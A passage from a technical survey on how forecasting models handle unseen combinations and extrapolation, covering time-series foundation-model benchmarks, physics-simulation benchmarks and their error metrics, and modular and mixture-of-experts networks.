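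The format of the input mattered more. After single-wave training, the synthetic error was 8.65 when the model read patches and 14.03 when it read one value at a time. Rounding each value to one of a fixed set of symbols, as the original Chronos does, raised the error to 17.04, worse than that of a flat-line forecast. Attention type, loss function and position encoding made no clear difference.

### Withheld pairs of periods

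Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, trained models to combine two repeating sequences of digits, withholding only certain pairs of periods from training. The model has to add the sequences position by position, keeping only the last digit of each sum, until the combined pattern repeats. For instance, 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2 give 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5. The model receives both sequences, so it doesn't have to separate them or predict them from their past, which makes the task more like arithmetic than numerical forecasting.

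The models trained on pairs of periods from 4 to 14, except the 16 pairs with both periods between 8 and 11. A second test used pairs with at least one period outside the training range. The table shows the percentage of digits each model got right. Random guessing would get 10% right.

| | Seen pairs | Withheld pairs | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transformer, 3 layers** | 94.7 | 29.8 | 22.6 |
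| **Transformer, 5 layers** | 99.8 | 36.4 | 24.4 |
| **Transformer, 7 layers** | 99.9 | 57.2 | 32.7 |
| **FANformer, 5 layers** | 89.5 | 41.7 | 19.4 |
| **Mamba, 5 layers** | 49.5 | 43.1 | 45.3 |
| **RWKV, 5 layers** | 64.4 | 62.6 | 60.4 |

FANformer, a transformer with built-in periodic functions, did not solve the problem. Mamba and RWKV, which process a sequence through a running internal state, lost little accuracy on new pairs, but they had not learned the seen pairs well. Liu and colleagues rightly warn that out-of-distribution scores mean little until a model fits its training data.

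The transformer's accuracy on withheld pairs rose to 56.5 percent when the researchers made the training data denser by narrowing the total range to periods from 2 to 11 and withholding only the pairs 6 with 7 and 7 with 7. Its accuracy outside the training range stayed at about 23 percent. When they replaced addition with circular convolution, a more complicated way of combining two sequences, the transformer's accuracy was 80.6 percent on seen pairs and 15.9 percent on withheld ones.

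Liu and colleagues conclude that transformers memorize periodic data and cannot represent the general rule. As they acknowledge, their proof considers only how the model encodes positions and leaves out the attention mechanism. Performance also improved steadily with extra layers, so a larger transformer might succeed. Larger T5 models, by contrast, recombined waves less well, but the tasks are too different to tell why the trends differ.

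Most of the withheld pairs also differ from the training pairs in the length of the answer, which is the least common multiple of the two periods. Periods 8 and 9, for example, give a length of 72, and no other pair in the range does. For 12 of the 16 withheld pairs, the length is unique in this way, so the model had to write an answer of a length it had never seen. Some of the failure may come from the new length instead of the new combination of periods. A generator that cut all answers to the same length would remove this possible cause.

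### Foundation models on simple patterns

Researchers cannot choose which series to withhold from a model that has already trained on a huge collection of them, but they can still use artificial signals to check whether it handles patterns with a known best forecast. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimpleTimeBench, a test of this kind with 28 signal generators in five groups: trends, fixed cycles, changing cycles, independent noise, and random processes such as random walks, whose best forecast is the last value.

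Without retraining, Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto used 208 past values to forecast the next 48. Chronos-2 did best overall and handled many patterns well. On exponential growth, however, its forecasts were too flat, and the real series moved 1.9 times as much from step to step as the forecasts did. On waves with a changing frequency, it did slightly worse than predicting the historical average.

All three models also leaned toward the historical average on trends and cycles. Their forecasts erred in that direction between 66 and 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would be unbiased. This measure ignores the size of the errors, though. On straight lines, Chronos-2 erred toward the average 98 percent of the time, but its error was only about 1 percent of what the historical average would have given.

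In another test, each target series came with an exact copy running 48 steps ahead, so the copy's last 48 values were the correct forecast. On random walks, adding the copy reduced Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of repeating the last value, although using those 48 values as the forecast would have reduced it to zero. When the researchers instead aligned the copy with the target and supplied its values for the forecast period, Chronos-2 used them almost perfectly, so its difficulty was in finding the delay.

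Moirai and Toto did worse when given the second series. On random walks, their error rose from about 1.1 times to about 5 times the error of repeating the last value. An unrelated second series raised their error almost as much. The two models' errors are nearly identical in several of these tests, which is odd because their architectures differ and may point to a problem in the test setup.

Chronos-2 did clearly benefit from a leading series in the experiment by Choi and colleagues, where the delay was at most 16 steps. But the delay is probably not the whole explanation, because Chronos-2 also gained little from two leading series with shorter delays. One was the flow at an upstream gauge on the Delaware River, which runs about 14 hours ahead of a downstream gauge. Adding it cut Chronos-2's scaled error from 7.16 to 6.74, while the error of DLinear, which was trained on the river data,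 fell from 8.82 to 6.69. The other was an artificial copy of Nvidia's share price, shifted by 16 days, which cut Chronos-2's error by 6 percent and DLinear's by 62 percent.

### What fine-tuning fixed and what it harmed

Ghoroghchian and colleagues then fine-tuned Chronos-2 by continuing its training on the artificial patterns. Training on exponential growth alone improved several measures on that pattern by more than 50 percent. The model could therefore learn the pattern, even though the way it rescales its inputs might have hidden the growth.

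Training on noise and random processes with leading copies also helped, but the model was still far from learning to copy. The median error relative to the simple baselines fell by about 25 percent. On random walks, it fell from 1.02 to 0.77 times the error of repeating the last value.

Forecasts of some patterns got worse in the same experiment. The error relative to the baselines rose by 14 percent on Cauchy noise, which has frequent extreme values, and by 3 percent on series with sudden impulses. On normally distributed noise, the relative error fell by 28 percent, but the average percentage error rose from 1.22 to 5.58. The relative error is the better guide for this noise because percentage errors become very large when the true value is close to zero.

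In the last experiment, the researchers trained Chronos-2 on the whole benchmark at once. Its median error relative to the baselines improved by only 1.4 percent, and it still made little use of the leading copies. They report that the model favored some patterns at the expense of others, so the small median gain hides some losses. More generally, they report that fine-tuning on specific tasks made the model worse at other basic patterns.

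The researchers suspect a limit in the architecture, because the patterns are simple and training had nearly stopped making progress. But they used only one model and one learning rate, and they concede that longer training or another method might help. Training on all the patterns together may also have given too little weight to the copying task, which the model learned better when trained on it alone.

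### Generating series from new descriptions

In a related test, models generate a series from a description instead of forecasting one from its past. *ConTSG-Bench* (Lan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such models on artificial and real data. Each description was a class label, a list of attributes or a text. A description might specify high volatility, a downward trend and several sudden shifts in level, a combination absent from training.

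The researchers measured how new a combination was by counting the attributes on which it differed from its nearest training examples. They then compared the closest 20 percent of test cases with the farthest 20 percent. They scored generated series by how often a separate matching model picked the correct description from a set of candidates. The matching model might itself be less accurate on new combinations, so they divided its accuracy on generated series by its accuracy on real ones.

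Most generators did worse on the farthest cases. The stronger ones lost more accuracy, but still did better there than weaker models did on the closest cases. Some models, such as TimeVQVAE, lost little or no accuracy because they barely followed the descriptions even on the closest cases, much like Mamba and RWKV on the digit sequences.

The distance measure does not fully isolate new combinations, because a test case can also be far from the training data when one of its attributes is rare. The generator may not have learned that attribute well. The generators also have an advantage over most forecasters, because the description specifies which factors to combine.

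## Tests built from simulated physical systems

Simulated physical systems give researchers the same control as artificial waves, but follow rules closer to those of the systems scientists want to forecast. The researcher chooses an equation and a starting state, and a numerical solver computes how the system evolves. Most of these tests use partial differential equations, which specify how a quantity such as water height or fluid velocity changes at every point in space. The forecaster receives a few frames (snapshots of the whole field) and predicts the next ones.

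*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces *PhysBiasBench*, a benchmark for physics foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on simulations of many systems. It scores models on unseen combinations separately from extrapolation, which few tests of physical forecasters do.

### Eight equations on a five-by-five grid

The benchmark varies how complex the starting state is and how fast the system appears to change. Complexity has five levels, and what it means depends on the equation:

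| Equation | What it describes | What rises with complexity |
|---|---|---|
| **Gray–Scott** | Two chemicals that react and spread | Number of blobs at the start, 1 to 5 |
| **Wave** | Ripples on a surface | Number of blobs at the start, 1 to 5 |
| **Fisher–KPP** | A population that grows and spreads | Fineness of the starting pattern |
| **Swift–Hohenberg** | The formation of regular patterns | Fineness of the starting pattern |
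| **Burgers** | A simplified flow with steep fronts | Fineness of the starting pattern |
| **Kuramoto–Sivashinsky** | Chaotic flame fronts | Fineness of the starting pattern |
| **Decay** | Swirling fluid that gradually slows down | Fineness of the starting pattern |
| **Kolmogorov** | Swirling fluid driven by a steady force | Fineness of the driving force |

Kolmogorov flow is an odd case, because the driving force is part of the equation. Its "starting-state" axis therefore changes the rule as well.

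To vary the apparent speed, Chu and colleagues skip frames. The solver saves 100 frames of each trajectory, and the forecaster sees every frame, every second frame, and so on up to every fifth. The wider the spacing, the more the system changes from one input to the next. Training uses only three of the 25 cells:

| Complexity | Spacing 1 | Spacing 2 | Spacing 3 | Spacing 4 | Spacing 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
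| **1** | both out | complexity out | complexity out | complexity out | both out |
| **2** | time out | **trained** | unseen | unseen | time out |
| **3** | time out | unseen | **trained** | unseen | time out |
| **4** | time out | unseen | unseen | **trained** | time out |
| **5** | both out | complexity out | complexity out | complexity out | both out |

Six cells are unseen combinations. The other sixteen lie outside the training range in time scale, complexity or both.

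Each of the three training mixtures has 300 trajectories per equation. The simple mixture takes 200 from the least complex trained cell and 50 from each of the other two. The balanced mixture takes 100 from each cell, and the complex mixture takes 200 from the most complex cell and 50 from each of the other two.

The five architectures are DPOT, GPhyT, MORPH, MPP and Poseidon. Each has a medium-sized variant trained from scratch, plus small, medium and large variants that start from pretrained weights. All of them learn to predict one frame from the previous five. In the main test they then roll out ten frames, and the error of each frame is

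error = ‖û − u‖ / ‖u‖

where u is the true field, û is the forecast and ‖·‖ measures overall size. A perfect forecast has an error of 0, and a forecast of zero everywhere has an error of 1.

### Unseen combinations cost less than a new time scale

The table shows the mean error over all models, equations and cells in each group:

| Test cells | Simple mixture | Balanced mixture | Complex mixture |
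|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained** | 0.240 | 0.225 | 0.224 |
| **Unseen combination** | 0.298 | 0.282 | 0.283 |
| **Complexity out of range** | 0.304 | 0.287 | 0.288 |
| **Time scale out of range** | 0.436 | 0.428 | 0.424 |
| **Both out of range** | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.416 |

With the simple mixture, error is 0.058 higher on unseen combinations than on trained cells, and 0.196 higher on unfamiliar time scales. Extrapolating in complexity raises error barely more than an unseen combination does, and when the time scale is also unfamiliar, it does not change the average error further.

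Generalizing to more complex initial states may be easier because, in most of these equations, what happens next at a point depends mainly on the field nearby. An initial state with five blobs contains much the same local shapes as one with four. For the wave equation, the ripples from several blobs are the sum of the ripples from each.

Simulated videos show a similar contrast between combination and extrapolation. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators to continue clips of simple moving shapes. In one experiment, each clip contained four of eight possible objects, making 70 possible sets. The generators were trained on 60 sets and tested on the other 10. As the training data grew from 600,000 clips to 6 million, the share of test videos that looked physically implausible fell from 67 percent to 10 percent.

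More data and larger models did not help when balls had sizes or speeds outside the training range. For a ball moving at constant speed, a large model trained on 3 million clips had a velocity error of 0.012 within the range and 0.427 outside it. One experiment measured implausible videos and the other measured velocity error, so comparing them shows that extrapolation responded differently to more data, but not how much harder it is.

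### A mean of ratios and a ratio of means

Chu and colleagues also report a relative measure called ShiftDamage. For each model and equation, they divide the error in a test cell by that model's mean error on the three trained cells for the same equation, then average these ratios. For unseen combinations with the simple mixture, ShiftDamage is 2.46, but the mean error rises only by a factor of 1.24, from 0.240 to 0.298.

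Two invented cases show how both numbers can be correct:

| | Error on trained cells | Error on unseen combination | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard equation** | 0.40 | 0.44 | 1.1 |
| **Easy equation** | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |
| **Mean** | 0.205 | 0.245 | 3.05 |

The mean of the ratios is 3.05, but the ratio of the means is 0.245 / 0.205, or 1.20. If bᵢ is the error on trained cells in case i and rᵢ is the ratio, then

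ratio of means = Σ bᵢrᵢ / Σ bᵢ

The ratio of means therefore gives the hard equation 40 times the weight of the easy one, while the mean of ratios weights them equally. The two measures are equal when the ratios are uncorrelated with the errors on trained cells. In the benchmark, the mean of ratios is about twice the ratio of means, so the largest ratios must tend to occur where the errors on trained cells are small.

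Those errors vary enormously. On trained cells with the balanced mixture, the median error for Fisher–KPP is 0.011, while the medium-sized MORPH model has an error of 1.33 on the wave equation, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere. A rise from 0.011 to 0.055 counts as fivefold damage, although 0.055 is only a quarter of the benchmark's average error on trained cells.

Hyndman and Koehler (2006) point out in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* that relative errors can have an undefined mean and infinite variance, because the error in the denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero. The denominators in ShiftDamage are averages over many frames, so the problem is milder, but a few small denominators can still dominate the overall average.

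Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommend the geometric mean for normalized results. The geometric mean of a doubling and a halving is 1, whereas their ordinary mean is 1.25. For the two invented cases, the geometric mean is √(1.1 × 5), or about 2.3. The forecasting benchmark *fev-bench* (2025) uses the geometric mean and limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100.

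Medians are another option, and Chu and colleagues report them for the cells outside the training range. With the balanced mixture, they are much closer to the ratio of means than to ShiftDamage:

| | Ratio of means | Median ratio | Mean ratio (ShiftDamage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complexity out of range** | 1.28 | 1.3 | 2.55 |
| **Time scale out of range** | 1.90 | 1.9 | 4.75 |
| **Both out of range** | 1.86 | 1.6 | 4.75 |

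An unfamiliar time scale thus roughly doubles the error in a typical case and increases it much more in a minority of cases. Those cases matter to anyone who needs a model for one of the easy equations, where the error can grow fivefold with little effect on the overall average.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Unseen combinations have a lower mean error than out-of-range complexity with all three mixtures, but a higher ShiftDamage. ShiftDamage also puts accurate models at a disadvantage because their denominators are small. DPOT had the lowest average first-frame error of the five architectures and the highest ShiftDamage, 8.66. That figure alone doesn't show that DPOT is less accurate than the others on unfamiliar cells.

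### Different mixtures, pretraining and size

Moving from the simple mixture to the complex one lowered the mean error by 0.016 on trained cells, 0.015 on unseen combinations and 0.012 on out-of-range time scales. Nearly the whole gain therefore carried over to unseen combinations, and the ratio of means rose only from 1.24 to 1.26. Chu and colleagues argue that such gains carry over poorly, because ShiftDamage for unseen combinations rose from 2.46 to 2.77, but the raw errors suggest a milder conclusion.

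Most of this improvement came from switching from the simple mixture to the balanced one. Switching from the balanced mixture to the complex one mainly raised accuracy in some cells and lowered it in others. Error fell by 9.5 percent in the trained cell with the widest spacing and the most complex starts, but rose by 7.6 percent in the trained cell at the opposite end of the grid. Every mixture draws on the same three cells, so these comparisons don't test whether training on more combinations would help.

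Pretraining had mixed effects. Chu and colleagues compared medium-sized models with and without it, averaging over all 25 cells. The pretrained model was worse in 15 of the 40 architecture–equation pairs, an effect known as negative transfer. The average change was a loss of 2.3 percent, but it would be a gain of about 2.7 percent without one pair, Poseidon on Fisher–KPP, where pretraining roughly tripled the error.

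On the three trained cells, the pretrained Poseidon model was slightly more accurate than the one trained from scratch, with an error of 0.016 instead of 0.019 in the fifteenth predicted frame. The tripled average error must therefore come from the other 22 cells, so a test on only the trained cells would have missed it.

Farazpay and Bora (2026) found negative transfer in a separate, smaller experiment in *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models*. They pretrained a network on four other equations, then trained it on 16 trajectories of the Burgers equation. Its error was 0.186, compared with 0.094 for a network trained only on those 16. With a single Burgers trajectory, the pretrained network did slightly better, but the difference was within the uncertainty. Pretraining on an artificial smooth rule with no physical meaning was roughly neutral, so the harm seems to have come from the related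 equations. Four equations are very few for pretraining, and Farazpay and Bora do not extend the result to larger collections.

Larger models usually did better in the benchmark. The large variant was the best of the three pretrained sizes in 23 of the 40 pairs, but 20 of the 80 results for medium and large models were worse than those of the small model. Nine of these 20 came from MORPH, and six of the 20 were worse by 3 percent or less. The evidence that larger models do worse therefore comes mostly from particular architectures and equations.

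### A good first frame and slow error growth

To measure how fast errors grow in a rollout, Chu and colleagues also divided each model's average error over ten predicted frames by its error in the first frame. Across the 160 combinations of model and equation, this ratio had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with the first-frame error, so a model that predicts the next frame well is about as likely as any other to have rapidly growing errors.

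First-frame error is still useful for choosing a model. Its rank correlation with ten-frame error was 0.86, because first-frame errors differ so much between models. DPOT's average first-frame error was 0.019 and Poseidon's was 0.072, so DPOT often remained more accurate even though its errors grew about twice as fast. But when two models have similar first-frame errors, differences in error growth can reverse their ranking. On the wave equation, the large MORPH model had a first-frame error of 0.053 and the large Poseidon model had 0.080. By the fifteenth frame, MORPH's error was 1.27 and Poseidon's was 0.61.

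Slow error growth doesn't always mean a model is stable, because a model that starts with a large error has little room to get much worse by this measure. On the same equation, Poseidon trained from scratch started with an error of 0.37 and reached 1.02, about the error of predicting zero everywhere.

### What skipping frames tests

Skipping frames changes the time scale but not the equation, so a forecaster could in principle use what it learned at other spacings. Predicting one step at spacing 5 is the same as predicting one step at spacing 2 and then another at spacing 3, both of which appear in training. But the forecaster is trained only to predict a whole step at the spacing it is given, so training does not encourage it to combine shorter steps.

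In the wave equation, the longest ripple repeats every 100 saved frames. In the forecaster's input, it repeats every 50, 33 or 25 frames at the three trained spacings, and every 100 or 20 at the out-of-range spacings. The forecaster therefore has to extrapolate in frequency, and ShiftDamage is around 9 at both out-of-range spacings. A real system that speeds up because its viscosity or temperature has changed could behave quite differently, since its equation would have new coefficients.

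"Out of range" also refers only to the benchmark's own training data. Wiesner, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Physics Foundation Model*, pretrained GPhyT with spacings from 1 to 8 so that it would learn to infer the time scale from its input frames. The pretrained GPhyT models had therefore already been exposed to varied spacings, though in other simulations.

Spacing also changes how much of a trajectory the forecaster is trained on. Every sequence starts at frame 0, and training uses its first 15 frames, which end at frame 28 of the original trajectory at spacing 2 and frame 56 at spacing 4. A simple start at spacing 4 is meant to test an unseen combination, but it also includes late states of simple starts that were absent from training. Some of the added error could come from those states.

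Likewise, ten predicted frames cover 20 original frames at spacing 2 and 50 at spacing 5, which makes the wider spacing harder for chaotic systems, even for a model trained on it. The longer span can't explain the failures at spacing 1, where the forecast covers only 10 original frames. To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, the benchmark would need models trained on all the cells.

### Linked and unlinked training cells

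The three combinations of spacing and complexity used for training lie on a diagonal, so if the two effects simply added, the training data would not determine the result for any unseen combination. The models still did fairly well, probably because their input is the fields rather than just two labels, and because the spacings and complexities are close to one another. Since no two training combinations share a spacing or complexity, the benchmark can't test whether such overlap makes unseen combinations easier to predict. Adding complexity 3 at spacing 2 and complexity 4 at spacing 3 would link the three in a staircase, and keeping the total at 300 trajectories would make the comparison fair.

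Serrano, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Generalization for Physics through Neural Operator Splitting*, used a design that does supply a link. Their equations add up separate physical effects:

∂u/∂t = μ₁F₁(u) + μ₂F₂(u)

F₁ might be advection, which carries a pattern along, and F₂ diffusion, which smooths it out, with strengths μ₁ and μ₂. Only one effect is active at a time in training, but both are active in the test, at strengths within the training range. Nothing changes when neither effect is active, so that corner of the grid is known in advance. The rate of change with both effects is then the sum of the two rates seen in training.

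A forecaster that adds these rates could solve the test, but ordinary networks often failed to do so. The table shows relative errors, averaged over the predicted frames:

| | Advection + diffusion | Nonlinear advection + diffusion | Frictionless flow + diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MPP** | 0.270 | 0.050 | 0.273 |
| **FNO** | 0.318 | 0.031 | 0.241 |
| **Zebra** | 0.893 | 0.022 | 0.198 |
| **GEPS** | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.786 |
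| **DISCO** | 0.170 | 0.085 | 0.572 |
| **DISCO with splitting** | 0.015 | 0.056 | 0.066 |

The last row uses the same trained DISCO model with a different forecasting procedure. DISCO produces a small network for each system in its training data. The procedure searches for a set of these networks that best reproduces the first frames of a new system. It then forecasts by applying the chosen networks one after another within each time step, which approximates adding their rates of change.

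The trained weights stay fixed, so the large improvement over plain DISCO shows that the model had already learned usable versions of the separate effects. Adding rates is the correct way to combine these effects here, because Serrano and colleagues built the equations that way. Even so, four of the five ordinary models beat the procedure on nonlinear advection with diffusion.

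## Networks that learn to divide the work among modules

DISCO's splitting procedure combined small networks for separate physical effects. Modular networks aim to do this within a single forecaster. They consist of several submodels, called modules or experts, and the division of work among them is learned during training. If one module learned how demand affects the electricity price and another learned how renewables affect it, the forecaster would only need to combine them in a new way for the windy winter evening. The potential benefit grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with three levels each form 59,049 combinations but have only 30 levels to learn.

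### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture of experts, each expert makes its own forecast, and a router (or gate) decides how much each one contributes. Sun, Kudrat and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts for Time Series Analysis*, write the forecast as a weighted sum:

y = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w_M f_M(x)

Here f₁ to f_M are the experts and x is the input. The router is usually a small network that computes a score s for each expert and turns the scores into weights:

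w_m = e^(s_m) / Σ e^(s_j)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three experts forecast prices of 130, 70 and 10 euros, the combined forecast is about 105 euros.

This is soft routing, in which every expert contributes. Sparse routing uses only the k experts with the highest scores, which saves computation because the others don't have to run. In the example, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27 if k is 2, and the forecast rises to 114 euros. If k is 1, the forecast is 130 euros.

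Sun and colleagues describe the experts as covering different regions of the input space, which divides the work by regime rather than by factor. One expert might learn the prices of mild, windy days and another those of calm winter evenings, but a windy winter evening falls in neither region. The same formula also allows a division by factor. For example, one expert could output 4D and the other −4R, with the router always giving each a weight of one half. On the windy winter evening they would output 280 and −140, which average to the correct price of 70 euros. Both divisions can fit the five seen prices perfectly, so the training error does not favor the one that generalizes.

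Sun and colleagues also warn against copying routers from language and image models, which typically route each piece of input separately. A single value in a time series, such as a price of 70 euros, often fits several regimes.

### Recurrent independent mechanisms

Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, apply the modular idea to a network's memory. Many physical processes run separately most of the time, like two balls that affect each other only when they collide. An ordinary recurrent network connects all its units, so to keep four processes fully separate, it would have to learn a weight of exactly zero for three quarters of its connections. The recurrent independent mechanisms of the title are small recurrent networks that each have their own state and weights. At each time step:

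1. Each module uses its current state to compute how much attention to give the input and how much to give a blank alternative.
2. The k modules with the least attention on the blank become active.
3. The active modules update their states, each with its own weights, while the others keep theirs unchanged.
4. The active modules read from the states of all modules through a second attention step.

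In one test, networks had to read a short sequence, wait through blank steps and then reproduce the sequence. They were trained with 50 blank steps and tested with 200. The modular network's error stayed at 0.00. The error of an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, rose from 0.00 to between 3.56 and 4.32, depending on its size, and a transformer's error rose to 0.54.

In another test, the networks read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time. They trained on images of 14 by 14 pixels and then had to classify larger ones. The table shows the percentage they got right, averaged over three runs.

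| | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4 of 6 modules active** | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| **5 of 6 modules active** | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| **6 of 6 modules active** | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
| **LSTM (600 units)** | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| **Transformer** | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

The best setting clearly beat the other networks on larger images, but networks with five active modules had no advantage. Accuracy also did not rise or fall steadily with the number of active modules, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

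Goyal and colleagues also trained networks on videos of four bouncing balls and tested them on videos of six to eight, then did the reverse. Over rollouts of 35 frames, the modular network had lower errors than an LSTM, and doubling the LSTM's size barely changed the gap. Of the three tests, this one comes closest to a new arrangement of known parts, because each ball in the new videos moves by familiar rules. But all three tests change a length, a resolution or a number of objects. None withholds a particular combination of factor levels that appeared separately in training.

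### What has to go right on an unseen combination

A modular forecaster can predict an unseen combination reliably if three things hold:

- **The modules have specialized by factor.** If one module has learned "calm winter evening" as a unit, it can't supply the effect of high demand alone.
- **The router chooses correctly on unfamiliar input.** In training, 70 GW of demand always came with little wind. A router that learned to recognize calm winter evenings by their demand will choose the wrong module when the wind blows.
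- **The outputs combine by the right rule.** A weighted average suits the additive price rule, but it would miss the surcharge for overloaded power lines, even with perfect modules for demand and renewables.

To check these conditions, researchers use data whose structure they know.

### Does training find the right division?

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, generated data from 2 to 32 known rules. In the simplest task, each example has two input numbers and a label c that says which rule applies:

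y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

Each modular network had as many modules as there were rules, so in a perfect division each module would handle one rule. Mittal and colleagues compared four designs:

- a single network that receives the numbers and the label
- a modular network whose router also receives both
- a modular network whose router receives only the label
- a modular network with the correct module for each rule fixed in advance

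They trained about 20,000 models, including attention and recurrent versions trained on more complicated tasks. The networks with fixed, correct routing usually did best, and their advantage grew with the number of rules. Networks that had to learn the routing generally beat the single network, but often only by a small margin. With few rules, the single network was sometimes better. Even the routers that received only the label often failed to give each rule its own module.

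One common failure is collapse, in which the router neglects some modules and gives others several rules. Mittal and colleagues measure it for R equally common rules as

collapse = 1 − R × (share of the least-used module)

This collapse score is 0 if the router uses all modules equally and 1 if it never uses one of them. If the router uses four modules 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the time, the score is 0.6. A router that picks modules at random avoids collapse because it uses them all equally, but its modules don't specialize. Both collapse and specialization got worse as the number of rules grew.

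The out-of-distribution tests in this study used inputs with a larger variance or sequences of a different length, and again withheld no combinations. In the simplest task, only one rule applies at a time, so there are no combinations to withhold. The study is strong evidence that training often fails to find the right division even when the architecture allows it, but it doesn't show how a well-divided network would handle an unseen combination.

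Specialization is easier when the architecture already separates the factors. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes a network with four inputs and a separate block of units for each. Once the blocks were flexible enough, each learned the correct nonlinear function of its input, up to a scaling factor, even though the three fully connected layers after the blocks could have computed part of these functions instead.

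### Penalties that balance the router

Designers often try to prevent collapse by adding penalties to the training loss. Quiblier, Friedman and Ricci (2025), in *MODE*, use two of them for a mixture of K experts. The first is the average over all examples of

−Σ w_m ln w_m

which is zero when the router gives all the weight to one expert. The second uses each expert's average weight over many examples, w̄_m:

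Σ w̄_m ln(K w̄_m)

which is zero when the experts receive equal shares overall. The two penalties catch different failures of a router with two experts:

| Router | Indecision penalty | Imbalance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives each expert half the weight every time** | 0.69 | 0 |
| **Always picks the first expert** | 0 | 0.69 |
| **Sends half the examples to each expert** | 0 | 0 |

Any division into equal halves, even an arbitrary one, has a penalty of zero, so these penalties can't identify the factors. They can also penalize a correct division. If windy winter evenings make up 5 percent of the data, a router that reserves one of two experts for them has an imbalance penalty of 0.49. The penalties can therefore keep all experts in use during training, but the specialization has to come from the data or from other assumptions.

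### When modules can be recovered from data

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, did withhold combinations of modules. They used hypernetworks, which are networks that produce the weights of another network. Each module is a set of weights Θ_m, and each task mixes a few of them:

W = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M

The network then applies the mixed weights W to the input. A "teacher" network with known modules generated the data, and a "student" network of the same form had to recover the modules from inputs and outputs, without access to the mixing weights z.

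Schug and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and zero training error, the student's modules are a linear transformation of the teacher's. The student can then reproduce any mixture, including those absent from training. The theorem has three main conditions:

- Each module occurs in at least one training task.
- The training tasks link all the modules, so no group of modules occurs only in isolation from the rest.
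- The student is not too large compared with the teacher. If it has more modules than there are training tasks, it can store each task in its own module and learn nothing about their shared structure.

The need for links resembles the condition for additive rules, where the seen cells of the price table must form one connected graph. Suppose some tasks combine modules A and B and others combine C and D, but no task mixes the two pairs. The student might then store C and D with its internal units in a different order from A and B. Each pair would work, but mixing A and C would add the weights of unrelated units.

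If the conditions hold, the number of combinations needed in training grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The number of possible combinations grows much faster, and 20 modules taken three at a time form 1,140. In experiments with limited data, hypernetworks generalized to combinations withheld from training when the conditions held, while networks without this modular structure did not.

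These results show that training can recover modules that work in new combinations, but the setup removes two difficulties a forecaster would face. The student starts with the correct rule for combining its modules, because it uses the same rule as the teacher. It also fits the mixing weights to examples from each new task, so it doesn't need a router that works on unfamiliar input. A price forecaster could fit those weights only after observing some prices under the new conditions, which would be too late to forecast the first windy winter evening.

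The condition on size is also hard to apply in practice, since nobody knows how many modules a real market has. The condition may not be strict, and networks may be able to generalize without modules. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) later found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that standard networks can learn to generalize over tasks with shared parts when the data and the model are large enough.

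### Mixing linear experts over three regimes

*More Experts, Worse Dynamics* (Pandey, 2026) tested a mixture on time series that switch between regimes. Each series had 500 steps of a chaotic system (Mackey–Glass), 500 steps of a regular oscillation and 300 steps dominated by noise. The models had to predict the next value.

Each expert was a linear state-space model, which keeps an internal state, multiplies it by a fixed operator at each step and adds the effect of the new input. The router averaged the experts' operators, with weights that depended on the current input and the size of the internal state. For the first 15 rounds of training, the correct regime labels also helped guide the router. The training loss penalized unbalanced routing and experts that were too similar.

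Despite this help, the four-expert model's router sent most steps from all three regimes to the same expert. The model's average error over five random seeds was 0.0283, compared with 0.0258 for a single expert. Models with eight experts also did worse than the single expert, while models with two sometimes did slightly better.

Pandey calls this inverse scaling, meaning that larger models do worse, but the evidence is weak. The difference between one and four experts is not statistically significant (p = 0.53). The results show more clearly that training the mixture was unreliable. With four experts, the error was 0.033 to 0.035 for three of the seeds and 0.019 to 0.021 for the other two, where the mixture beat the single expert by more than 20 percent.

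Pandey then supplied the correct regime labels throughout training. The table shows the mean squared error in each regime.

| | Single expert | Four experts with regime labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Chaotic** | 0.0077 | 0.0027 |
| **Oscillating** | 0.0107 | 0.0176 |
| **Noisy** | 0.0563 | 0.0658 |
| **Overall** | 0.0200 | 0.0229 |

The overall error was still higher than with one expert. Pandey concludes that even perfect routing doesn't solve the problem, but the routing may not have been perfect. The labels only trained the router, which still had to recognize each regime from its limited inputs, and the model used two distinct experts for three regimes. The single expert's error is also much lower here than in the main experiment (0.0258), and this drop is larger than the difference between the two models.

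The study withholds no regime and no combination from training. Pandey reports an 80/20 split between training and test data but doesn't say how it was drawn. Averaging the errors in the table with weights of 500, 500 and 300 gives almost exactly the overall errors. The test data must therefore contain all three regimes in roughly their usual proportions, so they can't be the last fifth of a single series, which would be all noise. The experiment measures in-distribution error and can't show how either model would handle a new regime.

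### Why averaging operators damps an oscillation

Pandey also gives a mathematical reason why averaging the experts' operators can do harm. In these models, each part of an operator is a complex number

λ = r e^(iθ)

which multiplies the size of one part of the state by r and turns it by the angle θ at each step. With r below 1, the state gradually shrinks unless new input keeps it going.

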